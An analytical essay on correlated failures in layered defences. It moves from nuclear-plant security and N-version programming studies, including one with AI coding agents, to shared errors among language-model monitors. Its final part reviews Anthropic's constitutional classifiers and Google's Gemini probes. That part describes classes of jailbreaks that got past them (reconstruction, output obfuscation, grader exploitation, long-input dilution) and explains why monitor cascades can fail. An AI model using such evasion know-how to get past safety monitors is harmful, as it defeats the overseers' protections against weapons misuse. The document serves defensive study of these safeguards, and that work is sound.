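The NRC also stages mock attacks. The people playing the attackers study the plant's defences first, then decide whether to concentrate on one entrance or split up, and this freedom to choose can matter a lot.

Suppose a plant has two entrances, and an attack succeeds 30% of the time at entrance A and 20% of the time at entrance B. The owner can afford to cut these figures by a total of 28 percentage points. The owner could spend the whole budget on A, the weaker entrance, or divide it so that both entrances end up equally strong.

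| | Success at A | Success at B | Intruder picks at random | Attacker picks the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Harden A only | 2% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Harden both | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Against an intruder who picks an entrance at random, the two plans are equally good. Against an attacker who knows the defences, hardening only A leaves a 20% chance of success, because the attacker moves to B. Any further money spent on A is wasted. In general, the risk from random intruders is an average over the entrances, weighted by how often each is tried:

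$$R_{\text{random}} = \sum_i q_i s_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{adaptive}} = \max_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the chance that an attempt at entrance $i$ succeeds, and $q_i$ is the share of attempts made there. When the owner strengthens an entrance, $q_i$ stays the same for a random hazard, but an adaptive attacker changes it.

Historical records make this easy to miss. Suppose that 90% of past attackers used A because it was weaker. An analyst who expects that pattern to continue would calculate that hardening A cuts the overall chance of a successful attack from 29% to 3.8%. Because attackers would switch to B, the chance would fall only to 20%, more than five times the forecast. A screen that exempted B from protection because few attackers had tried it would do even worse. Developers who measure an AI monitor's miss rate on last year's attacks have the same problem.

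The example assumes the attacker knows both success rates. A poorly informed attacker would succeed less often, so the true risk may lie between the last two columns. Hardening could also lead the attacker to give up or go elsewhere, which would help this plant but perhaps not its neighbours.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

Risk analysts have disagreed about whether to put probabilities on attacks. Much of the argument concerned the US Department of Homeland Security, where analysts often calculated risk by multiplying the chance of an attack (threat), the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability), and the resulting loss (consequence).

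Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between these quantities. If attackers look for weak targets, the threat depends on the vulnerability. In the two-entrance example, an analyst who assigns half of the attacks to each entrance would estimate an 11% chance of a successful attack after A is hardened, when the true chance is 20%. Cox also argued that defenders can't use such scores to divide a budget well, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous.

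In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that even unbiased, well-trained experts can be wrong about an attack because the attacker may know things that they don't. Suppose that experts correctly estimate that a lock is broken on one day in ten. An attacker who can check the lock will come only on a day when it is broken, so the attack will succeed every time. The experts' 10% would predict the success rate only if the attacker chose days at random. Brown and Cox recommended looking for defences that work reasonably well across a range of possible probabilities.

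The National Research Council, which advises the US government and is unrelated to the nuclear regulator, published *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* in 2010. The review accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but found serious faults in how the department estimated and combined them. It found none of the department's risk methods, apart from those for natural disasters, adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. The exception makes sense, since forecasters can check flood estimates against later floods.

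*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues, 2010) defends a role for probabilities but accepts that no single method is likely to be enough. The practical case for using them is strong, because a government that spends more on airports than on ports is already acting as if it had compared the dangers. Writing down the estimates at least lets other people challenge them. Analysts can treat a probability as a degree of belief, break an attack into steps and revise the estimates when the defences or the intelligence change.

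This is a reasonable defence of estimates that analysts keep revising. It is a much weaker defence of a screen that lets an owner leave something unprotected for decades, because an attacker can respond to that decision long after the analyst made the estimate. An owner who relies on a low attack probability should at least recalculate it assuming the attacker knows which component is unprotected.

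### Predicting what the attacker will do

Cox favoured models based on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. In these models, the defender moves first and the attacker responds. The analyst works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then selects the defence that leaves the least damage.

To build one for the two entrances, the analyst needs the attacker's costs and gains as well as the chances of success. Suppose success is worth 100 units to the attacker, and an attempt costs 5 units at A and 15 at B. The expected profit is the chance of success multiplied by the gain, minus the cost. Before any hardening, this is 25 at A and 5 at B, so the attacker chooses A. If the owner reduces the chance of success at A to 2%, the profit there becomes −3 and the attacker moves to B. If the owner also halves the chance of success at B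 to 10%, the profit there becomes −5 and the attacker does not attack.

This would be a very good result for the owner, but it depends heavily on the assumption that success is worth 100 to the attacker. If success is worth 200, the same defences give the attacker a profit of 5 at B, and the attack goes ahead. The analyst has no reliable way to choose between 100 and 200. The result also depends on what the attacker believes about the defences, which other targets are available and whether the attacker cares about profit in this sense at all. People who are willing to die may not weigh losses as the analyst does.

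So game theory replaces one number that is hard to estimate, the probability of attack, with several others. It still improves on a fixed probability because it models the attacker as reacting to the defence and lets the analyst try many values to see which conclusions hold. Here the attacker switches from A to B under both values, which is useful to know even if nobody can predict whether B will be attacked.

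Mock attacks avoid some of these problems, since people search for the weakest route without anyone having to write down their preferences. But mock attacks reveal only the routes those people think of, and the attackers in the NRC's exercises stay within the design basis threat.

### Backup layers against an attacker

Some methods for making backups fail separately carry over from accidents to attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argued that it is valid to think about security in terms of probability, and that some basic results from reliability and safety research also apply to it. They examined how much redundancy and diversity help, and what "independence" between layers of defence means.

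Even when an attack is deliberate, probabilities can describe the defender's uncertainty about who will attack, what they will try and which faults they will find. The opening section's formula for two layers also applies unchanged to any given mix of attacks.

An attacker can change the mix of attacks, however. Suppose a guard post misses 1% of ordinary intruders and 50% of intruders with an unusual disguise. The owner can add a second post whose guards have the same training, or one that works differently and has the opposite weakness. Assume that within each kind of attack the posts miss intruders independently.

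| | Ordinary intruder | Disguised intruder |
|---|---|---|
| First post misses | 1% | 50% |
| Similar second post misses | 1% | 50% |
| Different second post misses | 50% | 1% |
| First and similar post both miss | 0.01% | 25% |
| First and different post both miss | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If 90% of intruders are ordinary, 2.5% of all intruders get past both posts when the second is similar to the first, compared with 0.5% when it is different. Someone who tested each second post alone would choose the similar one, because it misses 5.9% of intruders and the different one misses 45.1%. If every intruder then adopts the disguise, the share that gets past both posts rises to 25% with the similar post but stays at 0.5% with the different one.

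So diversity can help more against an attacker than against accidents, but it is harder to rely on. The owner in this example knew about the disguise, but a real attacker may look for a third approach that neither post can handle, and records of earlier attacks would not show how well the pair copes with it.

Of the safeguards against ordinary equipment failure, plain duplication helps least against deliberate attacks. It works well against wear because two identical pumps rarely wear out on the same day, so one can cover for the other. But an attacker who learns how to disable one pump remotely can probably disable both the same way.

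Attackers can also cause several failures at once. An insider might disable an alarm and open a gate while accomplices draw the guard away. In an accident, those three failures would coincide only by bad luck. The design basis threat includes inside help and diversions, so guards have to prepare for failures that an accident analysis would treat as unrelated.

Security also depends on how the owner arranges the components. An attacker has to get through both gates if one is behind the other, but only the weaker one if they are side by side. A backup control room keeps a plant running if the main one burns down, but if either room can operate the reactor, an attacker needs to capture only one.

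## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis pointed out that copying software also copies its hidden faults, so identical copies of a program can fail together even when nobody attacks them.

In the 1970s, Avizienis and Chen proposed a remedy called N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions on every input and uses the output that most agree on. With three versions, any one can be wrong without affecting the result.

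If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two of the three versions fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates concluded that each version would need less testing, and one proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

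### The 1986 experiment

Nobody had properly tested whether such programs fail independently before 1986. That year, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported an experiment in which 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads radar data, checks 15 conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

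The specification came from an earlier experiment and had been revised after that experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The students could consult reference books but not each other. They received 15 worked examples and tested their own programs, which then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program.

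They then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual radar event, so if such events happen every ten minutes, the test covered about 20 years of use.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and another 17 failed on fewer than one input in 1,000. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs:

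| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincidences happen by chance, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail on an input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

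The product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. Over a million inputs, this comes to about 126 coincidences, a tenth of the number observed. To measure the gap, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation expected under independence:

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $K$ is the number of coincidences. A $z$ above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and $z$ was 100.51.

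About half of the 45 faults found in the code involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether an angle was zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

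Similar training does not seem to explain the overlap. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

### Easy and hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate teams are not enough. Their model assigns each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the share of all programs people might write to the specification that would fail on it. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on that particular input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs $X$ that occur in use, this gives

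$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \left(E[\theta(X)]\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[\theta(X)]$$

where $E$ is the average and $\operatorname{Var}$ the variance. The squared average is what independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it makes joint failures more common.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the remaining, hard inputs. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs. This is 100 times the rate under independence, although the correlation in the opening section's two-layer formula is only about 0.1.

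The two teams in this example did not influence each other. If we don't know which input their programs received, one program's failure suggests that the input was a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too. Once we know the input, learning that one program failed doesn't change the probability that the other did.

Adding versions helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. For one assumed spread of difficulty, with programs failing on two inputs in 10,000 on average, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that it would take 17 versions to reduce the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. On very hard inputs, extra versions can even raise the failure rate. If 60% of possible programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three fails about 65% of the time, and votes with more versions fail even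 more often.

The model is more useful for explaining why independently written programs fail on the same inputs than for predicting how often they will. To estimate how difficult an input is, developers would need many such programs, and a real project rarely has them.

### Deliberately different methods

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that have to work in different ways, for example by using different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that each method has its own difficulty function, because inputs that are hard for programs written one way may be easy for programs written another way. The chance that both fail becomes

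$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \operatorname{Cov}[\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)]$$

The covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. If the inputs that are hard for method A are unusually easy for method B, and vice versa, both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The guard posts with opposite weaknesses in the previous section are an example.

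This is difficult to achieve when most inputs are easy for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for method A and a different 1% are hard for method B. Each program fails on 10% of the inputs that are hard for its method and never fails on the 98% that are easy for both.

| Each program's failure rate on the other's hard inputs | Both fail, per million inputs | Independence predicts |
|---|---|---|
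| 10% | 200 | 4 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 1 |

In the middle row, each program is ten times as reliable on the other's hard inputs as on its own, but the pair still fails together more than 16 times as often as it would if their failures were independent. For joint failures to be rarer than under independence in this case, each program's failure rate on the other's hard inputs would have to be below about 0.05%.

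Airbus required different methods for the software in its A320 flight controls. Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777, partly because the necessary restrictions on communication between engineers would have made it harder to catch mistakes in the requirements. Each company used more than one type of processor.

Another possibility is to run the same program on slightly different inputs. When one of the 1986 programs failed, Ammann and Knight changed the input slightly and ran the program again. The chance of another failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. The method requires few resources, but it helps little when a fault affects a wide range of similar inputs.

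### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, argued that the 1986 experiment had tested a careless version of their method. They said that its student programmers had no prescribed development process, the problem was small, the testing was weak, and the rules for keeping programmers apart were poor. They also cited their own UCLA study, in which teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

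Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voting system compares outputs, so counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail together. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from mistakes that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. The UCLA study had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence. Its specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the anti-missile program, because it prescribed many of the algorithms and data structures. This left less room for the programs to differ.

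The best evidence in the reply is a later NASA experiment in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs. Kelly helped run the experiment, which used methods close to those of the UCLA study. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor substitute for industrial teams, but they had no data showing that professionals' programs fail independently.

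Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. How much harm a missing answer does depends on the application. It is fairly harmless for a railway, which can turn its signals red when the versions disagree, but an aircraft's flight controls can't stop working mid-flight.

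### Three versions or one good one

Knight and Leveson had claimed only that calculations based on independence could badly overstate the benefits of N-version programming, not that it was useless. In 1997, Hatton argued that it was still worth the money, because three versions of ordinary quality would be more reliable than one version that took the same total effort to develop.

The 1986 data give this some support. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that a single program failed on about 698 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input per million, so voting was very useful but much less reliable than an assumption of independence would suggest.

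However, Hatton also assumed that the improvement from voting grows as the individual programs get better. To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from the 1986 data one at a time. The improvement fell to 7-fold after four removals, then rose as high as 92-fold after 15. Across six test conditions for the NASA programs, the improvement tended to be smaller where single programs failed less often. Voting reduced failures 64-fold in a condition where single programs failed on 0.64% of inputs, but only about 2-fold where they failed on 0.004%.

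These figures are also averages, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Hatton's conclusion is plausible for ordinary software, where each extra round of testing finds fewer faults. But almost none of the university experiments compared several versions with one version given the same total effort, so they can't settle the question.

### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

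The cost of writing a program several times used to limit interest in the method. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people have started experimenting with the method again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original anti-missile specification to 23 language models running in five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. Each model had to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and the researchers ran those programs on a million random inputs.

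Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent ($z$ = 29.2). One very poor program raises the number of joint failures expected by chance, so it is misleading to compare this excess with the larger one from 1986. The Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with an expected 2.7.

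Most of the failing programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several coding tools.

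Changing the language gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the coding tool may have helped slightly, since about 55% of failing pairs from different tools had identical failures, compared with 65% of those from the same tool.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, but most of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Without that program, the original average would have been about 173. The overall gain was about 3-fold, compared with 19-fold for the students. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI Codex failed, so a developer who chose any one of them would have done better than the average vote.

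The experiment, like the original, is limited to one small problem. It may also exaggerate the overlap between AI agents, because the problem has been public for decades and the models may have learned from some of the same flawed solutions. But a second replication in 2026, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites, also found substantial common-cause failure among programs written by coding agents.

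### Shared errors across language models

Language models often act as monitors as well as programmers, so it also matters whether they misjudge the same cases. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models the questions in ten benchmarks, five times each. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they took the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer.

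They then corrected for chance, because two models that are often wrong will sometimes agree by luck, and some wrong answers are likely from almost any model. The correction used the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models agreed on a wrong answer to the same question. A score of 0 means the two models agree no more than this predicts, and 1 means they agree completely.

Tieman and Markou also tried to use the pairs' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions to predict which pairs would overlap. Similarity in meaning was little help on its own, since the score averaged about 0.14 both for the pairs with the most similar answers and for those with the least similar.

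A measure based on file compression worked better. Two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when a program compresses them together. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this similarity that came only from how often each character appeared. On the adjusted measure, the most similar pairs had an average error score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the least similar. After they accounted for capability and meaning, the relationship was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four.

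So some models are more useful partners than others, although even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. The scores also understate the problem for a pair of monitors, because the correction for chance largely discounts mistakes that nearly every model makes, and both monitors would still miss the dangerous case when they make such a mistake.

#### Different vendors

A difference in vendor or model family is weak evidence that two models will fail on different inputs. Companies train their models on much of the same public text and code, and some models learn from the outputs of a common "teacher" model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same kinds of mistake. Earlier studies cited by Tieman and Markou found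 that models from different leading laboratories chose the same wrong answers more often than their individual error rates predicted.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring the overlap between a model that writes code and a model that checks it by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If the checker misses 60% of the writer's flaws but only 20% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the checker is a poor partner for that writer even if the two come from different vendors. A fixed-rule tool can be a better partner for the kinds of flaw it covers, as Yang's work combining text-matching rules with a language model suggested.

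#### More capable models

More capable models also seem to make more similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study by Goel and colleagues that found this pattern after correcting for chance agreement. Knight and Leveson suggested in 1986 that testing tends to remove unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. Training might have a similar effect on models, which could explain the pattern, though this is harder to establish.

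Models' errors can become more similar even as their joint failures become rarer. Suppose two models each miss 10% of dangerous cases, and 2% get past both. Their successors each miss 2%, and 1% get past both. The new pair lets through half as many cases, so it is safer. But the second model now catches only 50% of what the first misses, down from 80%. A developer who measured the overlap on the old models and assumed it still held would expect the new pair to miss 0.4% of cases rather than 1%.

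## Hardening the classifiers that block weapons misuse

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Users can sometimes get around this training with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model answer a question it would normally refuse. Some companies therefore add a safeguard classifier, a monitor trained to recognise one kind of dangerous content. Anthropic has published test results for two generations of these classifiers, including how often attackers got past them and the trade-offs of making them stronger.

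An input classifier checks the user's request. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through. Both are usually separate language models, which the company has to pay to run. A probe is a classifier that uses the numbers the main model already computes internally as it processes text, so it needs very little extra computing.

### Training data from written rules

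Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The forbidden list for chemical weapons includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The classifier also learns from the permitted list, which keeps it from blocking too many harmless questions.

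A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests and answers for every category. Anthropic makes more examples from these by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks, and adds harmless text from contractors. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new data without waiting for real attacks.

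The output classifier has to assess an answer before the answer is complete, so it is trained to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. In use, it updates this prediction after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and people without expertise can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they would need reliable, detailed help throughout.

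To look for universal jailbreaks, the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400). They had to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against the details that an unguarded model had given, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six.

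The model alone gave harmful answers to 14% of a sample of the testers' prompts. That fell to 2% after Anthropic added the input classifier, and to 0.5% with the output classifier as well. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

One report seemed to pass on all ten questions because a bug in the surrounding software sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Since the classifier had worked correctly, hardening it further would not have helped.

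Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers with a much longer list of permitted content. In an automated test on chemical weapons, thousands of synthetic jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post about the work, describes as not statistically significant. Classifiers trained by the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic when the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

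In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them found a universal jailbreak, and another found one that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

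Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a weapon maker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

These are fair points, but the 3,700 hours measure how hard it was to find the first universal jailbreak, not how often people would use one. The finder could share it with others, who could start using it within minutes and continue until Anthropic noticed. The earlier bounty had lasted a similar number of hours without producing a universal jailbreak, so going that long without one was weak evidence that none existed.

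### Partial jailbreaks

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks as failures. He thought a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues offer a partial answer with a simplified model of a weapons project. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so the researchers assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to every step of a ten-step project is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this calculation treats the steps as independent. A jailbreak that works on one step is more likely to work on the next, and the attacker can also try a different jailbreak wherever the first one fails.

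The partial successes may also have been less dangerous than they looked. In many of the best-scoring reports, the attackers exploited the grader, which they had found easier to beat than the classifiers. They used either very long answers that happened to mention the right details or questions reworded until they were nearly harmless.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Further testing exposed two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) calls them reconstruction attacks, which scatter a harmful request among harmless text, and output obfuscation attacks, which disguise the answer. Anthropic's two layers shared a weakness because the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the answer, and in both kinds of attack neither half looked dangerous enough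 by itself.

These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker would therefore get worse advice, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that weaken the model less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request. In a new round of testing, testers found two high-risk jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of classifiers. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. The exchange classifier required 50% more computing than the older pair because a larger model had to read every answer.

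### A cheap first stage

To reduce this overhead, Anthropic built a cascade in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm in the first stage adds only a little computation, so Anthropic can make that stage very sensitive without annoying users. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in this cascade. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* for the ICLR machine-learning conference presents that result as a demonstration of protection. However, the result depended partly on who did the testing. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

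In the final version, a probe replaced the small classifier. At each token, a linear probe multiplies the model's internal values, $a_t$, by a set of learned weights, $w$, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and the function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In one example, this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about eight billion.

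The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins with harmless text. A simple probe would learn to score that text as suspicious wherever it appeared. Anthropic therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and, in training, gave the most weight to the places with the highest scores for harm. This probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts.

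When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe was more useful than the small classifier in this combination because its scores were less similar to the larger classifier's.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
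| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computing required. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which was not universal. At the older pair's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four such jailbreaks, and luck could explain a difference that small. Between rounds, Anthropic also changed the rewards, half of the questions and the model behind the classifiers.

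Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, but that is relative to the 0.38% rate in the 2025 study. The final system refused about a third less often than the older pair in the table, but slightly more often than the two systems before it. Its 0.05% refusal rate is still low, at about 500 refusals per million exchanges, compared with 440,000 for the first prototype.

### Google's probes and very long inputs

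Google DeepMind has also put probes into the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that early designs broke down on very long inputs. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several programs, and an attacker can put a short harmful request anywhere among them.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If a harmful request is 100 tokens long and the whole input is 900,000, the request gets only about 0.01% of the weight in that average. This probe missed 99% of the long attacks. Using the highest scores instead avoids this problem, but a long harmless input then has many more chances to produce a high score by accident. One design of this type flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

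Google's solution was to move a ten-token window along the input, take a weighted average inside each window and keep the highest average. A harmful passage then stands out however long the input is, and a single odd token has less effect.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Gradual attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
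| Probe, highest scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Google trained the window probe only on short inputs. Training a probe on long inputs worked slightly better in this test, but cost 22 times as much because the internal values for a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory. Google also used a language model to search about 2,500 probe designs, and the best of them performed about as well as the window probe.

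The last two columns cover conversations that become malicious over several turns, and attacks that another model has rewritten to look innocent. The window probe solved the length problem but still missed 42% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Their overall error score can hide this, because it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is reasonable for a product with very few attackers among its users, but it means a probe with an overall error of 2.6% can miss many of the attacks a determined person would try. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes beat every language model they tested, but in their main results both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro score better than that probe.

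Combining a probe with a language model worked well. The system accepts inputs with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At one setting, it had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. At another, it sent 8% of inputs to Flash and had a lower error than either monitor alone. The margins of error overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

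### How the first stage can become the weak point

Misses add up in a cascade, as they do whenever a system blocks only what both layers flag. If the first stage fails to pass on a share $m_1$ of attacks, and the second stage misses a share $m_2$ of those it receives, then

$$P(\text{miss}) = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2$$

Suppose $m_1$ is 2% and $m_2$ is 1%. The cascade misses 2.98% of attacks, and even a perfect second stage would reduce this only to 2%. If an attacker raises $m_1$ to 50%, at least half of the attacks get through, however good the second stage is. A company that spends its whole hardening budget on the more sophisticated classifier may therefore gain very little.

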